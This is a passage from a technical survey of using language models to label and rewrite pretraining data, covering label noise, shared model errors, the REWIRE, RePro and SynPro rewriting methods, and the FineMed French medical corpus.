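| Labeller | Relabelled as positive, of 10 | Discarded | Kept as negative | Kappa with human labels | Search score |
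|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10 | – | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.312 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.341 | between 0.501 and 0.521 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 0.373 | 0.521 |

The search score is an average over 16 test collections, and higher is better. Cleaning with the 8-billion-parameter model lowered the score slightly compared with no cleaning, while cleaning with the 32-billion-parameter model raised it.

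Choi and colleagues suggest that the smaller model finds answers where there are none and promotes passages that are only partly relevant. The prompt may encourage this, since it lets the model give partial answers and supporting evidence, and permits "no answer" only if nothing in the passage is relevant. For the query "how do I remove limescale from a kettle?", a lenient model could copy a sentence that defines limescale. Such errors occur on passages that share a topic with the query, which the search engine must learn to tell apart from answers.

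The kappas differ much less than these effects do. They come from 500 query-passage pairs labelled by two people, who discussed their disagreements. The team chose the pairs so that every query had at least one negative that the model had relabelled. The sample therefore provides no evidence about queries for which the model missed every hidden answer.

### Unsafe pictures from a "0% unsafe" dataset

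Label errors aren't always the reason a filtered dataset produces a disappointing model. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained text-to-image models. For one, they removed all 96,000 pictures that the safety classifier LlavaGuard had marked as unsafe, 1.2% of the total. That model still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of 10,000 prompts, compared with 20.6% for a model trained on everything. Nine tenths of the prompts were designed to elicit unsafe images. On harmless prompts the rate was about 1%.

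To check whether LlavaGuard had missed unsafe pictures, the team rebuilt the dataset using only pictures that four classifiers all called safe. The model trained on it still had a rate of 13.6%. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the pictures in the original "0%" set. Adding known unsafe pictures as 1.2% of the dataset had raised the rate by 4 points, so another 1.0% might account for a little over 3 points, about what the stricter filter removed.

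Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the missed pictures are too few to explain the remaining unsafe images, and that the model can probably compose unsafe images from harmless parts. The four classifiers could all miss the same type of picture, but that type is unlikely to be the source, because LlavaGuard also judged the generated images and so can recognise the kind it marked as unsafe.

### Why a test can miss the errors

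Checking a dataset against the same labels used to build it will show no errors. The "0% unsafe" set had no unsafe pictures according to LlavaGuard, and only the other classifiers revealed the ones it had missed. The same problem is harder to see when a student model is tested on labels from its teacher, because any mistake the student has copied counts as correct. Random errors in those labels do show up, because the student can't predict them, and they make the student look worse than it is.

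Chen and colleagues measured both effects. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, tests whether a detector can tell if an answer is faithful to a set of source documents. Two detectors, both prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had these F1 scores on the same answers with different test labels:

| Source of the test labels | Detector with examples in its prompt | Detector with an optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
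| A commercial language model | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| People | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| People, with 15% of labels flipped at random | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The model-made labels were only 75% accurate. The detectors scored over 0.9 on them because they made mostly the same mistakes.

The distortion can be severe for rare categories. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated it for medical diagnosis and found that measured recall suffers most when the disease is rare and the labeller raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a diagnostic model finds 90 of them but also flags 10% of the healthy patients. A labeller marks all 100 ill patients as ill, along with 45 healthy ones. If the model's errors are independent of the labeller's, the model flags 90 of the ill patients and an average of 4.5 of the 45 mislabelled ones, so its recall appears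 to be 65% instead of 90%. If it instead flags all 45 mislabelled patients, its recall appears to be 93%.

### Three ways to expose hidden errors

The easiest check is to label each text several times with the same model and take the majority label. If the model errs at random on 30% of attempts, the majority of five attempts is wrong only 16% of the time. But if it errs on 70% of attempts for dialect pages, the majority is wrong 84% of the time, so voting makes this systematic error more frequent.

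*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that a model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In one test, GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Shuffling the answer options revealed that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Repeated labelling therefore works better if the wording or order of the prompt also changes. It is useful for finding doubtful labels, but a stable label may still be wrong.

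The next check is a second model from another family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim, here a bad page:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of bad pages that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of bad pages and the errors are independent, 4% of bad pages pass both. In tests with 15 open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. With these correlations, the formula gives 9.8% and 8.2%, so choosing the second model from a different family helps only a little.

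The measured improvement was smaller still. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9% across families; with another, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second model that makes fewer errors usually helps more than one that just comes from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models share more of their errors, so two strong models that are both wrong tend to be wrong in the same way.

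Researchers can prove that models share some errors without human labels, by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. A team could also ask a labeller whether a page suits a school lesson and, separately, whether it is unsuitable. This check would miss a labeller that gets both questions wrong, because its two answers would still agree with each other.

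When a model disagrees with a dataset's label, a person can decide which is right. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts relabelled texts on which language models disagreed with the existing labels. The more confident the models were, the more often the existing label was wrong, and where the models were most confident, the experts agreed with them more often than with the original labels. Combining more models and prompts found more errors. Reviewers with little time can therefore start with the disagreements where the models are most confident.

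Reviewing only the pages on which two models disagree misses the errors they share. In the example with 20% error rates, a second model from another family would reject 59% of the bad pages that the first one accepted, and one from the same family would reject 51%. To find the rest, people would also have to read pages on which the models agree. They should sample these by topic, source and dialect, because a random sample of 300 would contain only about three pages of a dialect that makes up 1% of the corpus. If a labeller gets 70% of that dialect's pages wrong, reading thirty of them would almost certainly reveal the problem.

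## REWIRE, RePro and SynPro: rewriting web pages for pretraining

A filter can only keep or discard a page, and strict filters discard about nine pages in ten. Rewriting lets builders use some of the discarded pages. WRAP (Maini et al., 2024) used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to paraphrase web text in the style of Wikipedia. Nemotron-CC, which Su and colleagues first released later that year, applied the idea to almost two trillion tokens. It kept the Wikipedia style for low-quality pages and turned better ones into question-and-answer pairs, summaries, lists of facts and textbook-like passages.

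### REWIRE: the page as a first draft

WRAP and Nemotron-CC mainly change the form of a text, whereas REWIRE, the method in *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), lets the model change the content too. REWIRE starts from Common Crawl pages filtered by simple rules but not by a quality classifier, and uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rewrite all of them.

The prompt presents each page as a draft by an AI assistant that was trying to complete a task. The model must infer the task, plan how an expert would approach it and then write an improved version. It should take details from the draft "whenever they are useful", remove noise and write at least as much as the original. The prompt does not forbid new facts. Given the kettle page, the model might infer that the task was to explain descaling, and so add a paragraph on citric acid.

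A fastText classifier then selects the top tenth of the rewrites. Nguyen and colleagues trained it to distinguish synthetic instruction data and popular explanatory posts on Reddit from random rewrites. It scores each rewrite without comparing it to the source page, so it can't detect what the rewriting model added.

The team mixed the selected rewrites with the top tenth of the original pages. About 82% of the rewrites came from pages that the filter for original text had discarded. These are average scores over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

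| Model size | Original text | Original text from a pool twice as large | Original and rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.9 | 29.4 | 29.9 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 36.9 | 37.5 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | 42.5 | 44.5 |

Adding rewrites helped more than doubling the number of original pages did. The result at 3 billion parameters depended on using a mix of 60% original and 40% rewritten text, since an equal mix scored only 36.4. Rewrites alone did worse than original text, scoring 27.0 at the smallest model size and 31.7 at the middle one.

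The method is expensive. Llama needed about 88,000 hours on H100 processors for every 100 billion tokens, and the team generated about 400 billion. At $3 an hour, the total comes to a little over $1 million.

### What TruthfulQA can show about the rewrites

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks adding hallucinations, statements a model has made up. To assess the effect, they tested the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer with a misconception. In the MC2 version, each question comes with a list of true and false answers, and a model's score is the share of probability it gives to the true ones. At 7 billion parameters, adding rewrites raised the score from 0.361 to 0.406, so the false answers still received most of the probability.

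The researchers call this test a proxy because it measures what a model learned from the whole dataset, not whether each rewrite was accurate. If Llama invented a casualty figure for an obscure battle, TruthfulQA would probably not reveal it. A score can also rise despite some bad rewrites if many good ones outweigh them.

The gain could even come from unfaithful rewriting. Llama 3.3 70B encodes far more knowledge than a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, and the smaller model can learn the correct facts that Llama adds to a page. A rewriter that kept strictly to its sources might therefore have produced a lower score.

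Repetition is another possible cause. The model without rewrites was trained on four passes over 34.5 billion tokens, while the model with rewrites was trained on two passes over twice as many distinct tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on twice as much original text, but they give no TruthfulQA score for it.

Two of their published examples are more informative about individual rewrites. One source page is spam, with random words around search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". Llama rewrote it as a clear guide with three methods for inserting a spreadsheet. The page contained no instructions, so the guide can't be faithful to it, and a reader would have to try the methods to know whether they work.

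The other page is a clumsy but readable text on surgery without blood transfusions. The rewrite is much better written and omits some Serbian advertising phrases. It also adds that such surgery reduces the risk of transfusion-related complications, a medical claim that the source doesn't make. Nguyen and colleagues use this pair to illustrate rewrites with high semantic similarity to the original.

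### RePro: paying a model to stay close to its source

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, a paper they first posted in October 2025, trained a small rewriter instead of prompting a large one. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. For each page, the training works as follows:

1. The rewriter writes eight versions.
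2. Automatic measures give each version a reward.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the eight versions from each reward and divides by their standard deviation.
4. The rewriter becomes more likely to produce versions that scored above the average and less likely to produce the others.

The reward combines one measure of quality with three of faithfulness:

reward = 3 × (quality after − quality before) + [BERTScore ≥ 0.65] + [same structure] + [length ≤ 1.25 × original]

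Each expression in square brackets is worth 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. The quality score comes from DataMan, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rates text from 1 to 5. BERTScore measures how similar the two texts are in meaning. For structure, Qwen3-4B compares their formatting, such as paragraphs and bullet lists.

These weights penalise unfaithful rewriting but don't rule it out. An unchanged copy scores 3, from the three faithfulness checks. A rewrite that passes all three and raises quality by one point scores 6, as does one that fails all three and raises quality by two points. The length rule has no lower limit, so only BERTScore discourages the rewriter from leaving things out.

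Yu and Xiong trained one rewriter from OLMo2-1B-Instruct and another from Qwen3-4B, on 41,000 pages. They then trained language models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text and tested them on 22 tasks, with the same scale as for REWIRE:

| Training data | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 19.0 | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| With WRAP | 19.5 | 28.3 | 34.0 |
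| With REWIRE | 20.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| With RePro (1-billion-parameter rewriter) | 21.7 | 29.7 | 36.7 |

RePro's gain was at least twice REWIRE's at every size, although its rewriter was 70 times smaller. RePro took 727 H100 hours to train its rewriter and process 72 billion tokens, compared with 63,360 for REWIRE. The REWIRE rewrites in the table came from a different pool of pages, but RePro also scored higher, 21.7 to 19.9, when both methods used the same pool and the same base model.

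Removing the three faithfulness rewards reduced the smallest model's score from 21.7 to 19.5. Yu and Xiong take this as evidence that faithfulness makes rewritten text more useful for training. But they removed all three rewards together, so longer and more uniform text may have contributed to the drop as much as changes in meaning did.

To check faithfulness more directly, the researchers extracted the key points of 30,000 original texts and tested whether the rewrites supported, omitted or contradicted them. RePro's rewrites supported about 95% of the key points. This measures how much of the source the rewrites keep, but a rewrite can keep every key point and still add false ones.

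An example in the paper shows the difference. The source page lists five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War. REWIRE's version and a version from a rewriter trained without faithfulness rewards both contain all five, so both would do well on a test of key points. REWIRE's version adds two true facts, the assassination of Franz Ferdinand and Winston Churchill's resignation. The other version gives 19 May 1915 as the start of the operation, but the naval attack began in February and the landings in April.

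Yu and Xiong write that RePro "strictly adheres to the original content and structure" in this example. Its rewrite is much closer to the original than the others are, but it adds that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", which are not mentioned in the source. It also replaces the bullet list with ordinary sentences, which counts as a failure under the instructions for the structure check.

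### How a similarity score misses a dropped "not"

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. A language model turns every token into a vector that depends on its context, and the program finds the most similar vector in the other text:

recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the tokens of the original and y₁ to yₙ are those of the rewrite. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Because precision and recall are averages over tokens, a single token has little influence on the score, even when the meaning depends heavily on it.

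Suppose that a page of 100 words contains the warning "Do not use vinegar in an aluminium kettle". One rewriter makes only small changes, and each word finds a match with a similarity of 0.95. Another does the same but drops "not", whose best remaining match has a similarity of 0.50. A third rewords the whole page correctly, so that the matches average 0.80. These similarities are invented for illustration:

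| Rewrite | Recall | Precision | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes, "not" kept | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Small changes, "not" dropped | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| Thorough and correct rewording | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The dangerous version loses 0.002 and still scores far above the correct rewording. In practice the vectors of the neighbouring words would also change a little, but even if the other seven words of the warning fell to 0.90, the score would still be about 0.944. All of these versions pass RePro's threshold of 0.65, above which greater similarity earns no further reward.

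The same arithmetic applies to "may" in "vinegar may damage the seal". One of RePro's published rewrites drops a hedge like this. In the source, someone answers a programming question in an interview with "i THINK" and a short calculation. The rewrite presents the calculation as fact, and the page's score on a quality classifier rises from the bottom 5% to the top 3%. The answer is correct, but the rewriter could have presented a wrong one as fact in the same way.

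### SynPro and the 96.1%

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) extends the method to a setting where original text is scarce. Its system, SynPro, can rephrase a page, as RePro does, or reformat it into up to eight question-and-answer pairs.

SynPro pretrains a language model until it stops improving, then retrains the two generators to produce text that this model has yet to learn. For this it adds a reward for data influence:

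influence = loss before − loss after

The loss measures how badly the language model predicts a generated text, before and after a short round of training on a separate reference set. If that training makes the text easier to predict, the text probably teaches similar things to the reference set. The generators then process the original pages again, and pretraining continues on the enlarged dataset.

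A 1.1-billion-parameter model given 2.2 billion tokens of original text averaged 51.7% accuracy on nine tasks when trained on repeats of that text, 53.2% with RePro and 55.8% with SynPro. A model with ample fresh original text averaged 55.6%.

The reported faithfulness of 96.1% concerns only reformatting. Yu and Xiong applied three generators to 1,000 pages that they had not used in training. A judge labelled a pair as faithful if the question was on topic and the source supported the answer:

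| Generator | Faithful |
|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-Instruct without further training | 34.8% |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 55.0% |
| SynPro | 96.1% |

The judge was a Qwen3-1.7B model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a closed Google model. It matched Gemini's labels 95% of the time on validation data. The same judge had supplied the faithfulness reward during training, so SynPro was evaluated on a measure it had already learned to satisfy.

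This matters because training removes the unfaithful pairs that the judge can recognise and leaves those it accepts. Suppose that the judge accepts every faithful pair and a share b of the unfaithful ones. The true share of faithful pairs is then

(0.961 − b) / (1 − b)

If the judge accepts 10% of the unfaithful pairs that remain (b = 10%), the true share of faithful pairs is 95.7%. If it accepts 80%, the true share is 80.5%. The judge's validation accuracy doesn't show which figure is closer, because the judge may make more mistakes on pairs from a generator trained to produce pairs it accepts. Yu and Xiong report no human check of the judge, whereas FineMed, a medical dataset, has a human-reviewed audit of 501 pairs.

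SynPro also reports a check that played no part in training. A separate program extracted names of people, places and organisations from the generated pairs and compared them with the source. Name recall was above 80% for 76% of SynPro's samples and for 62% of the untrained model's. This supports the claim that SynPro is more faithful, but by 14 points instead of 61. Matching names is a crude test, since an answer can name the right people but misstate what they did.

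A question-answer pair can also meet the judge's criteria without being very useful. In one published example, the answer to "What is the Delphi method?" gives only the method's origin in the American military of the 1950s and 1960s. The source supports this answer, but the answer doesn't explain what the method is.

The evidence that SynPro's rephrasing is faithful consists of similarity scores. Its average BERTScore was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the untrained model and 0.52 without the faithfulness reward. SynPro's texts were also the most similar to their sources when measured with a different embedding model that was not used in the rewards. Despite these averages, rewrites can still change the meaning of individual passages. In one example, the source advises nervous students to imagine "missing problems and staying calm" in a test, meaning getting some wrong, but the rewrite advises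 "bypassing difficult problems".

### How rewriting changes a whole corpus

Unlike an error in one rewrite, which affects a single page, drift affects the whole corpus. Models can pass on some traits that no reader would notice in the text, but other kinds of drift are easy to count.

Length is the simplest. Nguyen and colleagues compared samples of 100,000 texts, with lengths in tokens:

| Text | Average | Median | Longest |
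|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages, top tenth | 1,451 | 764 | 178,000 |
| REWIRE, top tenth | 719 | 695 | 6,688 |
| Nemotron-CC, Wikipedia style | 595 | 306 | 102,000 |

The median length of REWIRE's rewrites is close to that of the original pages, but their average length is half that of the originals because the very long texts have disappeared. The prompt required each rewrite to be at least as long as its source, but the model could generate only 8,192 tokens per page, including its planning. A training set made up mainly of such text would contain few long documents.

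Rewritten text also has a narrower vocabulary. In samples of equal size, original pages contained more distinct pairs of neighbouring words than REWIRE's text, which in turn contained more than three kinds of text from Nemotron-CC.

Niklaus and colleagues describe an extreme form of uniformity, which they call template collapse. They had small models turn web pages into mathematics problems. Of 10,000 outputs from a Qwen3 model, 7,619 began with "Problem:", while SmolLM2's outputs had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, all of Qwen3's outputs contained a problem and a solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Training on SmolLM2's text nevertheless gave a higher average score across four formats, 16.55 against 14.49 for Qwen3's. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this mainly to the variety of SmolLM2's text, though SmolLM2's fine-tuning had also included rewriting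 tasks.

Rewriting can also change a page's format and topic. Without the structure reward, RePro's rewriter produced too many texts in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. When Yu and Xiong replaced DataMan with a fastText quality score, the rewriter adopted an academic tone because that tone raised the score. For the Gallipoli page, it wrote that the text "outlines five significant facts", without listing them all.

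SynPro grouped 500 texts into eight clusters by meaning, and 99.2% of the rephrased texts stayed in the same cluster as their source, compared with 42.2% for the untrained model. With so few clusters, this test can detect only large changes of topic. SynPro's rephrased text was also somewhat more predictable than the original, which suggests it had lost some unusual wording.

None of the three teams reports a measure of dialect. Rewriting seems likely to remove some of it, because WRAP's prompt specifies the English of Wikipedia and RePro's specifies "high-quality and clear English". A rewriter that follows such instructions will turn a page in Scots or African American English into standard English, and the new version may get a higher quality score.

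### Lost and added certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often rewriting changes the certainty of a claim. They had five models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. A judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with its source without knowing which was which. The team checked the judge's assessments against those of 129 people on 240 pairs. The judge correlated more strongly with the group's average than a typical person did (0.47 against 0.34). The exact rates are uncertain because people agreed only weakly.

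Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind REWIRE, was the least reliable at plain paraphrasing. With REWIRE's sampling settings, it changed the certainty of 64% of the scientific findings and 38% of the radiology sentences. It strengthened and weakened the findings about equally often, but it weakened the radiology claims more often than it strengthened them. Qwen3 8B changed fewer sentences, but it increased certainty about twice as often as it reduced it. In one case, the original said a lung disease might explain an X-ray, and Qwen3 8B presented the disease as the definite cause.

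If a model strengthens some claims and weakens others, the changes may partly cancel out in training, as random label noise does, but a consistent loss of hedges would not. Llama may consistently remove hedges from longer texts. When Belem and colleagues gave the models whole abstracts, Llama strengthened claims 3.6 times as often as it weakened them, although people had not validated the judge for this task.

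Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to avoid unsupported content reduced the share of altered paraphrases only from 51% to 40%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal, which removed most of the overall drift but left many individual errors.

### Rewriting a rewrite

Errors can accumulate if a model rewrites its own output. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open-weight models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. Llama 3.1 8B did this through Thai with a news item about a lorry driver fined after stone slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car. By the tenth round, a bus had received the fine in the translation, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

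The damage depended on the language. On news texts, Llama's factual accuracy fell about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French. Restrictive prompts and less random generation slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

Paraphrasing within one language seems more stable. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), the similarity of most models' paraphrases to the original fell in the first round and changed little after that. But the meaning can keep drifting while the similarity score stays stable, as with the dropped "not". Belem and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round.

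REWIRE and RePro rewrite each page once. SynPro generates new versions in several rounds, but it always starts from the original page, so errors in one version don't carry over to the next. Errors can still carry over if people publish rewritten pages on the web and a later project crawls and rewrites them.

### Model collapse and mixing

A longer chain runs through the models themselves. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degenerate quickly if each learns only from the output of the one before, an effect known as model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Suppose that one page in 10,000 mentions a certain custom, and that a model reproduces all frequencies perfectly. A sample of 10,000 pages from this model will contain no mention of the custom with probability

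(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

A model trained only on that sample can't learn the custom, and neither can its successors. If the builders keep the original pages in every round, the custom stays in the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that adding synthetic text to the original data, instead of replacing it, avoids the collapse.

Current projects follow this approach, and it also improves results within a single round. Niklaus and colleagues compared training on rewritten text alone with an equal mix of rewritten and original text:

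| Format of the rewrite | Rewritten only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The original web text in DCLM scored 13.77. Mixing helped mainly on tests of everyday language and common sense, such as HellaSwag and PIQA, where the rewritten text was weak. It raised the tutorial format's score from below DCLM's to above it.

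The exact ratio mattered less. Every mix tested, from 10% to 90% rewritten text, beat DCLM, and the best results came at 60% to 80%. At 3 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues got better results with 40% rewritten text than with 50%, so the best share probably depends on the rewriter and the original text.

The quality of the original text in the mix had a large effect. Tutorials made from low-quality pages scored 9.63 when Niklaus and colleagues mixed them with low-quality originals, and 12.99 with high-quality ones. High-quality pages alone scored 11.82, so adding the rewrites helped.

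The same study found little benefit from large rewriters. With the mathematics prompt, rewrites from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 15.31 and those from the 27-billion-parameter version 14.76. A 4-billion-parameter model did help with REWIRE's more complex prompt. The team used the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 for its own dataset, FinePhrase, and produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100 hours, a twenty-fourth of what REWIRE needed.

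These scores don't show that small models are faithful rewriters. SynPro's judge rated only about a third of an untrained 1-billion-parameter model's question-and-answer pairs as faithful, and Niklaus and colleagues caution that text in the right format may still contain wrong arithmetic or stray from the topic. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results can't be compared directly, but a team that chose its rewriter by benchmark scores alone could easily end up with one that often changes what its sources say.

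Mixing restores variety but does little about such errors, because it can correct a false statement only if the correct one is also in the dataset. In REWIRE's mix, the original page was present for only about 18% of the rewrites. The filter had discarded the other originals, so the model learns only the rewritten version unless another page covers the same point.

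## FineMed: a medical rewriter audited on 501 pairs

Doctolib, a French company best known for booking doctors' appointments online, released FineMed, a French medical corpus, in June 2026. Its researchers had an open-weight model rewrite most of the documents. They compared a sample of the rewrites with their sources and reviewed some of the suspected errors by hand.

In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the corpus and the two models they trained on it, the DoctoBERT family. These are encoders, BERT-style models that label text rather than write it, for example by marking every drug name in a doctor's notes. They train by predicting hidden tokens, 15% to 30% of the text, from the words on both sides. Predicting a hidden "the" teaches a model little about medicine, so the team wanted text with many medical terms.

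### Three labels for each document

A classifier from Nvidia first picked out the health documents in three French collections: 18.9 million web pages from FineWeb-2, 2.1 million PDF files from FinePDFs and 38,600 Wikipedia articles from FineWiki. Three small student models, trained on labels from two Qwen3 models, then gave each document:

- a subdomain, such as clinical guidelines or commercial promotion, from a list of 15
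- an educational score from 0 to 5, using FineWeb-Edu's rubric adapted to medical students and clinicians
- a medical-term density.

The density is a simple ratio:

density = characters in medical terms / all characters

In "Take paracetamol for a fever.", the two medical terms take up 16 of the 29 characters, so the density is 0.55. The average for FineMed is 0.079. The measure does not depend on whether a text is true, so the false statement "Paracetamol causes fever." would score 0.64.

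People reviewed the categories and spot-checked scores while the team wrote the rubrics, but the published accuracy figures compare the students with Qwen3-235B. The student that finds medical terms has an F1 of 0.69 in that comparison and reads only 512 tokens from the middle of each document.

### Medical terms against educational quality

To compare filters, Huang and colleagues trained one small encoder per filter on medical pages from FineWeb-2. They tested the encoders on seven tasks from DrBenchmark, a French medical benchmark, and summarised the results as a Min-Max score:

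score = 100 × average over tasks of (x − worst) / (best − worst)

Here x is the encoder's F1 on a task, and "worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest F1 in the same comparison. The table also gives the plain average of the published F1 scores, with and without DIAMED, a task in which the encoder sorts clinical cases by type of diagnosis:

| Filter | Min-Max score | Average F1 | Average F1 without DIAMED |
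|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Educational score of at least 2 | 47.5 | 65.5 | 65.7 |
| Educational score of at least 4 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| Biomedical and clinical subdomains | 63.6 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Density of at least 0.1 | 78.3 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| Density of at least 0.2 | 71.3 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| Educational score of at least 4 and density of at least 0.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 66.4 |

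Educational quality was the weakest single filter by Min-Max score, and medical-term density was the strongest. The researchers argue that educational filters favour coherent prose with explanations for lay readers, which dilutes the specialised vocabulary. The team's release post, also called *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), describes a second summary measure, the average percentage of tasks on which an encoder beats each of the others. Both educational filters scored lower on this measure than no filter, at 31% and 40% against 45%.

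The Min-Max score makes the differences look much larger than they are. The density filter beats no filter by 33 points on that score but by only 1.9 points of average F1, and the F1 gain falls to 0.4 points without DIAMED. DIAMED results are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across repeated runs of the density-filtered encoder. The ranking of the filters is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the Min-Max scores suggest.

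### A gate, and a rule against inventing facts

To raise the density further, the team also had a model rewrite the documents. It adapted an existing method called Massive Genre-Audience reformulation (MGA), which works in three steps here:

1. The model decides whether the page has enough medical content to support a rewrite. If not, the program discards the page.
2. The model proposes several pairs of genre and reader, such as a drug information sheet for a pharmacist, and the program picks one at random.
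3. The model rewrites the page for that genre and reader. The style varies from full sentences to telegraphic notes, and from spelled-out terms to heavy abbreviation.

The first step, which the team calls a gate, is partly meant to stop the model from inventing facts. A model turning a vitamin advertisement into a hospital discharge summary would have to make up a patient. In a test on a million pages, the gate rejected about 27.5% of them.

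To save computing time on the full corpus, the team first removed documents with an educational score of 0 or a density below 0.01. This screen kept 89% of the documents that the gate would have accepted. The team took the gate's decisions as correct when calculating this figure, and doesn't report how often the gate accepts a page with too little content.

Under the rewriting prompt, the model must preserve doses, negations and markers of uncertainty such as "suspected". It must not add diagnoses, values, synonyms or clarifications that are missing from the source. The one exception is personal details, which it replaces with fictional ones. But it must also remove "rhetorical hedges", and the telegraphic style calls for as few function words as possible. The model therefore has to distinguish rhetorical hedges from markers of uncertainty, and "it seems to me" in a reply about treatment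 could be either.

### Similar scores from a judge, very different training results

Before choosing a rewriter, the team screened 19 model configurations on 10,000 web pages. Intellect-3, an open-weight model from Prime Intellect, gave scores from 0 to 5 to each configuration's 5,000 rewrites with the highest density of medical terms. The "factuality" score measured how well a rewrite avoided inventing facts, and the "faithfulness" score, defined more narrowly than usual, measured only how well it kept the medical content.

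Five models went on to a training test, in which the team trained an encoder on each model's rewrites of a sample of 100,000 pages:

| Rewriter | Factuality | Faithfulness | Min-Max score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.71 | 4.52 | 97.56 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.77 | 4.54 | 89.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 4.72 | 4.19 | 81.67 |
| None (original pages) | – | – | 50.36 |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.67 | 4.28 | 22.22 |
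| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.25 | 4.22 | 2.35 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-26B were almost equal on faithfulness, but GPT-OSS produced the worst training data of the five rewriters, while Gemma produced data far better than the original pages. Here the gap is large in plain F1 too. Averaged over six of the seven tasks (all but recognising time expressions), the encoder scored 39.7 when trained on GPT-OSS's rewrites, 47.2 on the original pages and 51.2 on Gemma's rewrites.

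GPT-OSS's lower factuality may explain part of the gap, but factuality can't explain the result for MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, which came close to Gemma-4-26B on factuality and beat it on faithfulness. The judge also scored only each model's densest rewrites, so it could have missed failures on pages with little medical content. The scores still had some value, because the two models with the highest faithfulness also produced the best training data.

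Qwen3.5-35B with the standard MGA method scored 27.50, well below the original pages. The release post suggests that standard MGA accepts pages with too little content and makes up the rest. This explanation fits the gate's purpose, but the team changed the gate, the rules and the range of styles together, so the test doesn't show which change helped.

The benefit of rewriting was much smaller with a million source pages:

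| Training text | Min-Max score | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 57.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B rewrites | 63.5 | 65.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B rewrites | 54.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B rewrites and original pages | 70.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B rewrites and filtered original pages | 81.6 | 66.1 |

Qwen's lead over the original pages fell from 47 points to 6, and its rewrites had a slightly lower average F1 than the originals. Gemma's rewrites fell behind on both measures. The best result came from mixing Qwen's rewrites with original pages that had passed the combined filter for educational quality and density.

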